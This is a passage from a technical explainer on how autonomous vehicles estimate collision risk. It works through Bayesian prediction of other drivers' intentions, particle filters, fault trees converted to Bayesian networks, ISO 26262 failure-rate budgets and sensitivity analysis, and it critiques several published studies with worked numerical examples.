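Suppose a car on a side road is nearing a junction where the AV has priority. The probability that it will yield is 0.9. Over the next half second it fails to slow down. Of drivers who mean to yield, say 20% would not yet be slowing at that distance, compared with 95% of those who don't. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.)

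| | Will yield | Won't yield |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of not slowing | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.275 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Yielding is still the more likely explanation. But if the probability of a collision is 0.6 when the driver doesn't yield and 0.01 when the driver does, the overall probability of a collision has risen from 0.07 to 0.21.

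Half a second later the car still hasn't slowed. In the predict step, if drivers keep their intention from one half second to the next with probability 0.95, the probability of yielding becomes 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.64. The car is now closer, so only 10% of yielding drivers would still be holding their speed. The update step then lowers the probability of yielding to 0.16 and raises the collision probability to 0.51.

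The predicted probability of yielding depends heavily on the 20% figure. If drivers at this junction tend to brake late, so that 60% of those who mean to yield would not yet be slowing, the first update lowers that probability only from 0.9 to 0.85.

If a parked van hides the car during the second half-second, there is no new evidence, so the probability of yielding stays at 0.64. Software that fills the gap by repeating the last speed reading would treat it as new evidence and arrive at 0.16 again. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) warn in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* that treating missing values as observed can make a prediction overconfident.

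### Particle filters

With two intentions and one yes-or-no measurement, the sums are easy. Real positions and speeds are continuous, the formulas for vehicle motion are not linear, and each car's behaviour depends on the others, so in general no one can calculate the result exactly. A *particle filter* approximates it with a large number of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is one complete set of values for the hidden variables, for example "means to yield, 22.4 m from the line, travelling at 9.1 m/s". At each moment the computer does three things:

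1. It moves every particle forward according to the model, with some random variation.
2. It gives each particle a weight proportional to P(zₜ | xₜ), the probability of the actual measurement if that particle were true.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

In the junction example, a set of 1,000 particles would start with 900 that yield and 100 that don't. After weighting, the groups have total weights of 900 × 0.2 = 180 and 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the new set contains about 655 that yield and 345 that don't. The estimated probability of any event is the share of particles in which it occurs.

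The approximation is worst for rare events. With 400 independently drawn particles, an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.02, which hardly matters. But an intention with a probability of one in a thousand would be missing from the set about two-thirds of the time, and the vehicle would treat it as impossible until a particle with that intention appeared by chance.

### Drivers who haven't seen the vehicle

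A driver who is willing to give way may still pull out because they have not noticed the AV. In *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hamlet and Crane (2015) therefore gave their network one hidden variable for what the other driver intends and another for where that driver thinks the AV is, if they have seen it at all. They estimated both with a particle filter.

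In a simulation of a T-junction, the AV approached at 48 km/h with right of way while another car waited at a stop sign. The waiting car would turn left across the AV's path with probability 0.75, and otherwise turn right. Its driver had a 5% chance of noticing the AV in each tenth of a second, or about 40% over the first second. If the filter inferred that the driver believed the road was clear and meant to turn left, the AV braked as hard as it could.

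In 1,000 runs the other car cut in 417 times. The filter detected all 417, and the AV avoided 98% of the collisions. The filter also predicted a collision in 13 of the 347 runs in which the other driver yielded, because in those 13 the driver noticed the AV at the last second. A simpler planner, which braked only once the other car had entered the AV's lane, avoided 47% of collisions in a similar set of runs.

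The setup of that comparison favours the network. The simulated driver followed the same rules that the network assumed, so the filter never had to predict behaviour it had no variable for. The rival planner was also about as simple as a planner can be. The simulation does show how much a second or two matters. At its braking rate of 4.9 m/s², a car travelling at 48 km/h needs 18 m to stop, and at that speed it covers 18 m in 1.4 seconds.

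### Comparing intention with expectation

In the early 2010s, predicting every car's possible trajectories and checking them all for collisions took too long if the model let cars influence one another. In *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013) instead compared what a driver intends to do with what the driver is expected to do under the traffic rules, and treated a mismatch as dangerous. This method, which they had introduced a year earlier in *Risk Assessment at Road Intersections*, doesn't require predicting trajectories.

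Their network therefore adds a variable for the expected manoeuvre. For each vehicle and moment, it multiplies four groups of probabilities:

P(Eₜ | all vehicles at t−1) × P(Iₜ | Iₜ₋₁, Eₜ) × P(Φₜ | Φₜ₋₁, Iₜ) × P(Zₜ | Φₜ)

E is the expectation ("go" or "stop"), and I is the intention, which combines "go" or "stop" with a path through the junction. Φ is the physical state and Z is the measurement. The first term is the only one that links different vehicles. For a car at a give-way line, the computer projects every vehicle forward at constant speed, finds the smallest gap in front of a vehicle with priority, and looks up the probability that drivers would consider that gap too short. For a car approaching a stop sign, the expectation is "stop" with probability 1 until the car reaches the junction.

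The second term describes obedience. If the driver's previous intention agrees with the current expectation, it stays that way with probability 0.9. If it disagrees, "go" and "stop" are equally likely. The system raises an alarm when, for any vehicle,

P(I = go and E = stop | all measurements so far) > 0.3

Lefèvre and colleagues chose 0.9 by judgement and say that it should ideally come from data. The choice has a larger effect than it seems to because it helps set the probability, v, that a driver approaching a stop sign intends to run it. Without measurements, each step changes v to 0.1 × (1 − v) + 0.5v, which settles at 1/6 whatever the starting value. At ten steps a second, this takes about half a second. The model therefore assigns a one-in-six probability to the driver ignoring the sign before it uses any measurements, and a measurement only about twice as probable under "go" as under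 "stop" is enough to cross the threshold. The output works as an alarm level, but a value of 0.3 doesn't imply that three in ten such drivers will fail to stop.

Lefèvre and colleagues first tested their method in simulation, on seven kinds of collision at a junction with stop signs on the minor road. They chose these because they account for 70% of accident scenarios at European junctions. In 240 simulated collisions and 240 safe encounters, the method missed no collisions and raised no false alarms. The alarm came at least 2 seconds before impact in 80% of the collisions, and at least 0.6 seconds before impact in all of them.

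On average, the system detected drivers who ran the stop sign a second earlier than drivers who stopped and then pulled out, because it could detect during the approach that the car wasn't slowing. The late alarms all involved left turns across oncoming traffic, where no line on the road marks where to wait and drivers vary a lot in how they turn.

An AV travelling at 48 km/h and braking at 4.9 m/s² needs 18 m to stop. An alarm 2 seconds before a potential collision leaves it 27 m, which is enough if it brakes immediately. A human who takes a second to react would not stop in time. If the alarm comes only 0.6 seconds before, even the AV would still be travelling at about 36 km/h on impact.

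Field trials followed at a T-shaped give-way junction. Two cars exchanged their positions and speeds by radio ten times a second, with a position error of about 2 m, and six drivers took turns driving them. The driver without priority was told only to carry out the manoeuvre in a way that felt dangerous or safe to them. In all 90 dangerous trials, the warning came early enough for a driver to avoid the collision by braking, and there were no false alarms in the 20 safe trials.

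With no false alarms in 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The 240 safe simulations lower that limit to 1.2%, but at that rate a driver who meets 20 such junctions a day would still get a false alarm about every four days. The simulations were also easy cases, because the cars always passed the crossing point at least 3 seconds apart. False alarms are more likely when the gap is tight but acceptable.

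The method also measures unexpected behaviour rather than the probability of a collision. In a 2014 survey, Lefèvre and two colleagues distinguish approaches that define risk as physical collision from those that define it as unexpected behaviour. Running a stop sign on an empty road is risky only under the second definition, while two cars that obey every rule but slide into each other on ice are at risk only under the first. To use the result in an expected-loss calculation, an engineer would still need the probability that a violation leads to a crash, and the loss if it does.

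### Adding a traffic-level forecast

In *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles*, Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen (2019) supplement the vehicle's own sensors with outside information about traffic. Traffic engineers can estimate from roadside detectors whether the current speeds and volumes on a stretch of motorway resemble those that have preceded crashes. This forecast, "collision-prone" or "safe", forms a new top layer of the network. An arrow runs from it to a variable that classifies each nearby vehicle as driving safely or dangerously. The layers below that variable represent the vehicle's motion and the sensor measurements.

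The training data for the traffic classifiers came from two sources. One was a simulation of 4.5 km of the M62 motorway in England, with 7,800 conflicts (near misses in which two vehicles would have met within 1.3 seconds) and 23,400 conflict-free cases. The other was two main roads in Athens, with 472 collisions and 917 collision-free cases. The vehicle-level data came from an instrumented car driven along the M1 for about an hour on 23 April 2017. The analysis covered the 48 seconds with the most hazardous vehicles nearby, where "hazardous" meant a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

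The published abstract reports an "enhancement" of up to 10% in collision-prone traffic, and the accepted manuscript reports 9%. This figure is the percentage by which adding the traffic forecast changes the model's estimate of the probability that a vehicle is driving dangerously. The estimate rose by up to 9% when the forecast was "collision-prone" and at least one vehicle was already below the 1.5-second limit. Nobody checked either probability, with or without the forecast, against what the vehicles went on to do, so the figure doesn't show an improvement in accuracy.

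When no vehicle was below the limit, a "collision-prone" forecast raised the output by up to 14%, a larger increase than when a vehicle was below it. A "safe" forecast lowered the output for hazardous vehicles by up to 8%. Katrakazas and colleagues obtained these figures by assuming each forecast in turn for the same 48 seconds. They consider the extra caution useful, but say the model needs further calibration for safe traffic.

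The model adds up indicators and divides by three times the number of vehicles in view, so its numbers aren't really probabilities. With one dangerous vehicle alone in view and a "collision-prone" forecast worth 0.77, the result is (1 + 1 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.92. Adding four harmless vehicles lowers it to (1 + 1 + 0.77) / 15 = 0.18, even though the dangerous one is no safer.

The 0.77 has its own problem. It is the average of the classifier's accuracy (77.6%) and its recall, the share of collision-prone cases that it catches (77.1%). The probability that traffic really is collision-prone after an alarm depends on how common such traffic is. A quarter of the simulated cases were conflicts, and the classifier raised a false alarm in 22.3% of the rest, so the correct figure for that dataset is

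0.25 × 0.771 / (0.25 × 0.771 + 0.75 × 0.223) ≈ 0.54

If only 1% of real traffic were collision-prone, it would be about 0.03. The layered structure could still be useful with a table that accounts for this, but the gain of up to 10% is not evidence that it would be.

### From prediction to manoeuvre

Predictions are useful when they help the AV choose what to do. For this purpose, Lefèvre and colleagues included a formula for the probability that at least one driver's intention conflicts with what is expected, given that a particular vehicle makes a particular manoeuvre. An AV could compare this probability for changing lanes and for staying in its lane. Iberraken and colleagues went further for motorway driving, using a sequential decision network to link the prediction to a choice of manoeuvre.

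Deciding in sequence matters because the AV can abandon a manoeuvre after starting it. Suppose it is about to overtake a lorry, and a car behind in the next lane has a 0.1 probability of speeding up into the gap. If that happens, pulling out leads to a collision with probability 0.2, so the overall probability of a collision is 0.02. Now suppose the AV repeats the prediction as it starts to move across. If it recognises the acceleration in time in 80% of cases, and returning to its lane then prevents 90% of the collisions, the probability falls to 0.02 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.0056. An estimate that left out the chance to turn back would therefore be more than three times too high.

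The AV's first move can also help it learn what another driver intends. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) combines Bayesian updating of the AV's estimate of the other driver's intention with "active probing", in which the AV acts to make that intention clearer. For example, an AV might edge towards the lane marking and see whether the car behind makes room. This may also persuade an undecided driver to make room, so the model has to predict how people respond to the AV as well as what they would have done anyway.

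### What learned predictors have taken over

Most trajectory prediction now uses neural networks. During the shift to them, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) combined Bayesian and neural networks in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*. They used a Bayesian network to generate motorway scenes, with variables for each car's speed, its distance from the car in front, and its driver's attentiveness and aggressiveness. They simulated each scene many times to estimate the probability of a collision 10 to 20 seconds ahead, and trained a neural network to predict that probability directly. The Bayesian network supplied dangerous examples, which real recordings lack because US drivers crash only about twice per million miles. In their simulations, a driver's attentiveness and aggressiveness became more informative the further ahead they predicted.

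By November 2026, according to *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026), the best predictors were predominantly transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe one family of them at Waymo, the robotaxi company. They trained on 447,000 hours of human driving. From 5 seconds of history, the models generate the next 11 seconds for eight road users, which can include the AV, by choosing a small movement for each one at every step, much as a language model chooses the next word:

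P(all movements | scene) = product over steps t and road users m of P(movement of m at t | everyone's earlier movements, scene)

This looks a lot like a dynamic Bayesian network. As in Lefèvre's model, road users choose independently within each step but react to what everyone did before. But here each movement can depend on the whole sequence so far, and no variable stands for "means to yield". If the model represents intentions at all, it does so in its learned weights. Its prediction error fell as a power law with the computing power used in training, and its simulated driving improved too. Another 100,000 hours of data would not improve a table that experts fill in by hand in the same way.

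An AV can use such a model to estimate the probability of a collision by generating many futures and counting those that contain one. If 12 futures out of 1,000 contain a collision, the estimate is 1.2%. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10% of its true value would take about ten million futures. Wulfe and colleagues had the same difficulty in their simulations, so they generated dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then corrected for the excess.

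Good forecasts of recorded traffic also don't guarantee good decisions. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) feeds futures sampled from a learned predictor into a planner and tests the planner in a simulator. The other vehicles in the simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the AV does, so the test can't show whether a real driver would have braked for the AV.

### Where explicit networks are still used

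Researchers still use explicit networks for narrower questions, where a few named possibilities are enough. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one to estimate whether a driver in the next lane will yield or pass, and *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses one to predict lane changes and cut-ins. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) treats a moving target's goal as a hidden variable and updates its estimate about 547 times a second. The goal can change at any time, which Hamlet and Crane's model did not allow.

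Imperfect measurements are one reason to keep using a Bayesian network. Datasets for training learned predictors usually contain tracks that were cleaned up after the drive. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* gives the example of Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 scenes from six cities, and warns that such clean tracks don't necessarily reflect the uncertainty on the road. A dynamic Bayesian network represents sensor error in a separate layer, which an engineer can change when the sensor changes.

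Kılınç and colleagues designed their 2026 lane-change predictor to use these advantages. It estimates whether a driver will move left, move right or stay in lane within the next 1 to 6 seconds, using the same predict and update steps as the junction example. They tested it on drone recordings of German motorways, all made in sunny daytime weather, and deleted measurements at random to imitate sensor failures. One version learns how probable each combination of speeds and distances is for each intention. When a measurement is missing, this version sums over all its possible values instead of guessing one. Carrying the estimate forward in time also stops the prediction from flipping with every noisy frame.

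Their second version puts a learned classifier inside the Bayesian filter. The classifier's output must be corrected because it is P(intention | measurement), whereas the update step uses P(measurement | intention). Dividing the output for each intention by that intention's frequency in the training data gives a number proportional to P(measurement | intention). Suppose 3% of frames precede a move to the left and the classifier gives such a move a probability of 30%. The corrected weights are 0.30 / 0.03 = 10 for a left move and 0.70 / 0.97 = 0.72 for everything else, so a filter that starts from 3% correctly arrives at 30%. Without the division, the filter would count the rarity of left moves twice and arrive at 1.3%.

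## Tracing component failures to collisions

An AV that correctly predicts what other drivers will do can still hit them if its brakes fail. To estimate how often a component failure leads to a collision, engineers usually start with a fault tree. Converting the tree to a Bayesian network also lets them reason from effects to causes and include causes other than component failures.

### Fault trees

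The accident at the top of the tree is the *top event*. Engineers write down what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, until they reach *basic events*, such as a failed chip, whose probabilities they can look up or estimate. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

Suppose the top event is that a vehicle doesn't brake for a person in its path. Either the brake controller fails, or the vehicle detects nobody because both the camera and the lidar have failed. Take invented probabilities of 0.0001 for the controller, 0.01 for the camera and 0.02 for the lidar over some period. If the parts fail independently (sensors that share a power supply don't), then

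P(camera and lidar both fail) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.0003

A *minimal cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, which are failure of the controller alone and failure of both the camera and the lidar. The controller is therefore a *single point of failure*. Engineers can list the minimal cut sets before they have any probabilities, so the sets are useful early in a design.

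### From gates to probability tables

Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, a paper first presented in 1999, give rules for the conversion. Each basic event becomes a yes-or-no node without parents, and each gate becomes a yes-or-no node whose parents are the gate's inputs. A component that appears in several places in the tree gets only one node. The logic of each gate becomes a conditional probability table. For two inputs, the probability that the output event occurs is:

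| First input | Second input | AND gate | OR gate | Relaxed AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

When the gate tables contain only zeros and ones, the network gives the same probability for the top event as the fault tree. It also makes it easy to calculate backwards from a failure to its causes. If the vehicle in the example has failed to brake, the probability that its camera has failed rises from 0.01 to 0.67, and the probability that its controller has failed rises from 0.0001 to 0.33.

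Calculating backward from a system failure can change which component is most likely to have failed. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of an industrial controller with three parallel channels. After 400,000 hours, any given input unit is slightly more likely to have failed than any given output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Once the whole system has failed, the output unit is more likely to have failed (0.204 against 0.172), because the input side has more backup.

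The relaxed AND gate in the last column comes from *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025). Its inputs are misses by two sensors, and its output is a miss by the software that combines their data. Gansch and colleagues relaxed the gate because their model describes the objects in a picture but not the pixels or bits, so it can't trace every error exactly. The software might retain an object from an earlier frame that both sensors now miss, or wrongly discard one that only a single sensor has detected.

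The 0.0001 entries matter more as the sensors improve. If each sensor independently misses one object in 10,000, the strict gate gives a joint miss rate of one in 100 million. The relaxed gate gives about three times that rate, and most of its misses are objects that one sensor detected.

An OR gate can be relaxed too. In a *noisy-OR* gate, each cause i that is present brings about the effect with its own probability cᵢ, and a *leak* probability ℓ covers causes that nobody has listed:

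P(effect) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × product, over the causes present, of (1 − cᵢ)

Portinale and Bobbio apply a noisy-OR gate to a power failure in a system that can borrow a spare supply 30% of the time, so c = 0.7. With a leak of 0.0001, the system goes down with probability 0.70003. The leak serves the same purpose as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick wanted on every list of scenarios. A noisy-OR gate also needs far fewer numbers than a full table. For an effect with ten causes, it needs eleven instead of 1,024. However, engineers can no longer use minimal cut sets, which don't make sense when a combination of failures might not cause the top event.

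### Failure rates and FIT

The probability that a part has failed depends on how long it has been running. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it has failed by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is very close to λt when λt is small. A constant rate means that an old part that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. That is more plausible for a chip than for a brake pad.

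Failure rates for electronic parts are very low, so engineers state them in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours. A part rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in 10 million hours, and the probability that it fails within 10,000 hours is 1 − e^(−0.001), or almost exactly 0.001.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, sets targets in FIT. It grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016), the rate at which random hardware failures cause a hazard must be below 10 FIT for ASIL D and below 100 FIT for ASIL C. The 100 FIT limit is only recommended for ASIL B, and ASIL A has no limit.

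The article analyzes an electric power-steering system in which a chip that drives the steering motor can fail and turn the wheels without a command. This happens at a rate of 28 FIT, which would exceed the whole ASIL D allowance. A safety check compares the motor current with its expected value and cuts the power if they disagree. It catches 90% of these failures, leaving 2.8 FIT. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has broken down. A Bayesian network can express this in one small table, where the probability of unwanted steering given a chip failure is 0.1 if the check works and 1 if it doesn't.

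These calculations apply to random hardware failures. A software error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so its failure rate per hour depends on the traffic as much as on the software. The article warns that analysts may therefore overlook software errors, and that they also tend to assume events are independent because the tree shows them separately.

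### Hazards without a malfunction

A camera in perfect condition can fail to recognise a person in a dark coat at night. This isn't a malfunction, and the hardware part of ISO 26262 explicitly excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). ISO 21448 covers such hazards and calls their causes "functional insufficiencies", which include inadequate specifications as well as poor performance (ISO, 2022). It leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262. ISO lists both standards for revision.

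A failure can fall under more than one safety standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. It has a further category for combinations, which often involve both standards. For example, rain can get in through a cracked lens and blind the camera, which combines a hardware fault with interference from the environment.

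Under ISO 21448, a condition that exposes a weakness is a *triggering condition*. The simplest way to put one in a fault tree is with an AND gate, so that the vehicle fails to detect a person if it is dark and the detector is bad in the dark. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a basic event for insufficient performance by a learned sign classifier, alongside the usual failures. But basic events are yes-or-no and independent, so they can't represent degrees of darkness or the tendency of bad conditions to occur together.

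A Bayesian network can give the condition several values and draw an arrow from it straight to the sensor's misses. In Gansch and colleagues' example, one sensor misses 0.8% of close objects and 6.4% of distant ones in heavy traffic. Another has trouble with small or hidden objects. Traffic also affects how much is hidden: 27% of small objects are largely hidden in heavy traffic, compared with 1% of large objects in light traffic. (Gansch and colleagues made up these data to resemble a real system.)

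Perception data can mislead designers in the same way that crash records can make braking look dangerous. Gansch and colleagues give an example with weather, brightness and a camera that misses 5.5% of objects overall. From their tables, the camera misses 4.8% of objects in bright scenes, but this lower rate is due to the sunny weather in most of them, so it does not show that brightening every picture would help. If every scene were bright whatever the weather, the miss rate would be 5.9%, compared with 5.1% at medium brightness. Brightening the darker pictures would raise the overall miss rate to 5.66%, while moving them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

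People also have to propose the triggering conditions. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023), experts examine selected scenes and suggest conditions that might explain the detector's poor performance. The researchers add these conditions to the network and test it again.

### A 100 FIT budget for collisions

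Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, apply the whole procedure to an AV, with a collision as the top event. Their tree has 29 basic events in five groups:

- **Sensors (5):** failure of the camera, lidar, radar, satellite navigation or motion sensor.
- **Perception (14):** errors in combining sensor data, recognising and tracking objects, and locating the vehicle.
- **Decision-making (3):** a wrong path, a delayed response, or failure to avoid an obstacle.
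- **Motion control (3):** failure of the accelerator, brakes or steering.
- **External (4):** weather, road conditions, lost communication and cyberattacks.

They allow a total collision rate of 100 FIT, the recommended limit for ASIL B, but acknowledge that the standard intends this limit only for random hardware failures. They assign failure rates to the basic events at random, subject to that total. Over 10,000 hours, the total rate gives a collision probability of 0.001. They convert the tree to a network, recalculate the rates, and report that perception contributes 46.06 FIT, more than any other group.

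The network was checked against the fault tree, and both give a collision probability of 0.001. They have to match if the conversion is correct, because the network's tables are the tree's gates written as zeros and ones. The check would catch a typing error in the conversion, but it can't show whether either model is right about collisions.

Where does the 46.06 come from? All five sensors share one AND gate, and six of the perception events are in pairs that must occur together. At these rates such coincidences are so rare that they add practically nothing. The remaining 18 events are single points of failure, and their reported rates add up to exactly 100 FIT:

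| Group | Single points of failure | FIT if all 18 had equal rates | FIT reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 44.4 | 46.06 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 16.7 | 18.85 |
| External | 4 | 22.2 | 18.93 |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.7 | 16.16 |

Perception comes first because it has the most boxes. If an engineer left the vehicle unchanged but merged perception's eight single points into three (combining data, recognising objects, and tracking and locating), the total would fall to 13. With equal rates, perception's share would then be 23 FIT, behind the external group's 31.

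Entering a collision as evidence doesn't help either. If an event always causes a collision and has a rate of λᵢ FIT, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of λᵢ/100 that it caused a given collision. For an event with a rate of 6.46 FIT, the probability is 6.46%, so the calculation just returns the random input in different units.

The tree's structure is also a problem, because its AND gate means that sensor failures cause a collision only if all five sensors fail. At the reported rates, the probability of that is about 10⁻²¹ in 10,000 hours. A car that has lost its camera, lidar and radar but still has satellite navigation counts as safe.

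The perception events have the opposite problem. "Failure to detect existing objects" has a rate of 6.46 FIT, or once in 155 million hours, while the camera detector that Cao and colleagues tested missed more than half of all labelled pedestrians, counted frame by frame. Most of those misses would be harmless, since the person is far away or the detector finds them a moment later. The event in the tree must therefore mean a miss that ends in a collision. A risk model should calculate the probability that a miss leads to a collision, but here that probability is an unstated part of the input.

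Dai and Kantarci introduce the rates as targets for designers, which is a more charitable way to read them. If a company wants no more than 100 FIT in total from 18 single points of failure, each can have 5.6 FIT on average. An even split is a reasonable start, though a sensible company would allow more for the parts that are hardest to improve. The 100 FIT limit is very strict. At an average of 30 mph, the US crash rate of about two per million miles is 60,000 FIT, or 600 times as much.

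### The follow-up with detector data

The second case study in Dai's master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), has better inputs. Its top event is a failure to detect objects correctly. Some of the probabilities come from running PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The rest come from published work and expert judgement. Weather and occlusion (how much of an object is hidden) each have four values and an arrow to missed objects.

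Dai then entered a detection failure as evidence and compared the probabilities before and after:

| Event | Before | After a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% |
| Weather | 37.78% | 45.76% |
| Missed object | 12.81% | 17.30% |

When detection fails, the weather condition is present with probability 45.76% and occlusion with probability 58.72%. The thesis describes these figures as contributions to the failures, but occlusion is present about half the time anyway. A failure makes occlusion only 1.19 times as likely, which is fairly weak evidence that occlusion is to blame.

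In the fault tree, a missed object is enough by itself to cause the top event. If the same is true in the network, applying Bayes' theorem to the row for missed objects gives an overall probability of detection failure of 0.1281 / 0.1730, or 74%. A detector that failed that often would be unusable, so these can't be the probabilities for ordinary traffic. The thesis still improves on the earlier paper, because someone with more recordings could correct its tables. Dai acknowledges that the expert estimates are subjective and may differ between experts.

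### Estimates from experts

Many parts of an AV are too new, or fail too rarely, to have useful failure records, so analysts ask people who know the equipment for estimates. "Of 10,000 pedestrians within 30 m on an unlit road, how many would the software miss for a full second?" is a better question than "How reliable is the camera at night?", which each expert may interpret differently.

Each expert should answer alone before any discussion, so that the most senior person doesn't set the number for everyone. Analysts usually ask for a low, a middle and a high value, because a single figure doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Experts tend to make these ranges too narrow. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed one remedy, in which analysts include some questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should.

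Combining the experts' answers also requires choosing how to average them. Suppose three experts put the probability of a miss at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.037, which mostly reflects the third expert's answer. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 0.01. For rare events, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of experts.

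Dai suggests representing different opinions with an extra parent node, which keeps the disagreement in the model until data resolve it. Here the node would have three values, one for each expert being right. With equal weights, the network starts from the ordinary average of the three estimates, 0.037. If the camera then detects 100 pedestrians in a row, the third expert's estimate becomes very improbable, and the weighted average drops to 0.0036.

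Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to take the probabilities from data, because people are better at judging what affects what than at estimating probabilities. This is sound advice when data exist, but otherwise the next best option is to find out which guessed probabilities substantially change the network's predictions.

### Which estimates matter

Two standard measures answer different questions about a basic event E and a top event T. The first is *Birnbaum importance*, which for independent events is

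P(T | E occurs) − P(T | E doesn't occur)

The first measure is how much the top event depends on E, however rare E may be. In the braking example it is almost 1 for the controller, 0.02 for the camera and 0.01 for the lidar. The second, *risk reduction worth*, is P(T) divided by P(T | E doesn't occur). A perfect controller would reduce the probability of the top event from 0.0003 to 0.0002, so its worth is 1.5. A perfect camera would reduce it to 0.0001, for a worth of 3. The top event therefore depends more on the controller, but improving the camera could reduce its probability more.

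In Dai and Kantarci's tree, each of the 18 single points of failure has a Birnbaum importance of almost exactly 1, so any ranking of them has to come from their failure rates rather than from the tree's structure.

Neither measure takes account of how uncertain an estimate is. For that, analysts vary each estimate over its plausible range, hold the others fixed, and see how far the result moves. Suppose the controller's probability comes from a parts handbook and is right to within a factor of two, the lidar's is about as good, and the camera's is an expert's guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten:

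| Estimate varied | Range | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00012 to 0.0021 |
| Lidar | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.0002 to 0.0005 |
| Controller | 0.00005 to 0.0002 | 0.00025 to 0.0004 |

Analysts often plot these ranges in a tornado chart, which stacks them as horizontal bars with the widest at the top. Here the camera has by far the widest bar, so it should be the focus of the next round of testing. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) similarly found that, in a model of how an AV's limited awareness leads to accidents, some parameters had only minor effects while others needed careful estimation.

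When causes are related, analysts should estimate the effect of each one by intervening on it. In Gansch and colleagues' example, both sensors together miss unoccluded objects about 60% less often than average. If engineers could prevent occlusion without changing anything else, misses would fall by only 49%. The two figures differ because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic.

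In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Ground Vehicle Optical Systems*, Reyes Duran, Robinson and colleagues (2013) changed one input at a time in a network built from fault trees for a lidar and a pair of cameras. All its probabilities were estimates. The probability of injuring a pedestrian was initially 6.29%, and rose to 9.07% in poor lighting, 15.70% with a misaligned camera and 16.50% with a misaligned lidar receiver. With every listed part known to be working, it was still 3.82%, which Reyes Duran and colleagues attribute to hardware failures and other defects that the model doesn't identify. About three-fifths of the estimated risk therefore comes from causes that have no node in the network, and varying the listed inputs can't identify them.

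## Predicting the effect of a fault in a moving vehicle

The same fault can be harmless at one moment and fatal at another, depending on what the vehicle is doing. A fault tree misses this because it gives each failure a fixed probability of leading to an accident. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran driving software on a real onboard computer connected to a simulator and withheld camera frames. With 10% of frames missing, the car completed 94% of its runs behind another vehicle and 89% of its sharp turns, but only 55% of its overtaking manoeuvres. With 1% missing, it completed at least 97% of each.

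### Safety potential

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, put a number on how much a vehicle can afford to go wrong. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and the chip company NVIDIA, built a tool called DriveFI that searches for dangerous faults in AV software. It relies on a quantity they call the *safety potential*:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

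Here d_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel before it hits an obstacle, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The vehicle counts as safe while δ is above zero both along the road and sideways. The edge of the lane counts as an obstacle.

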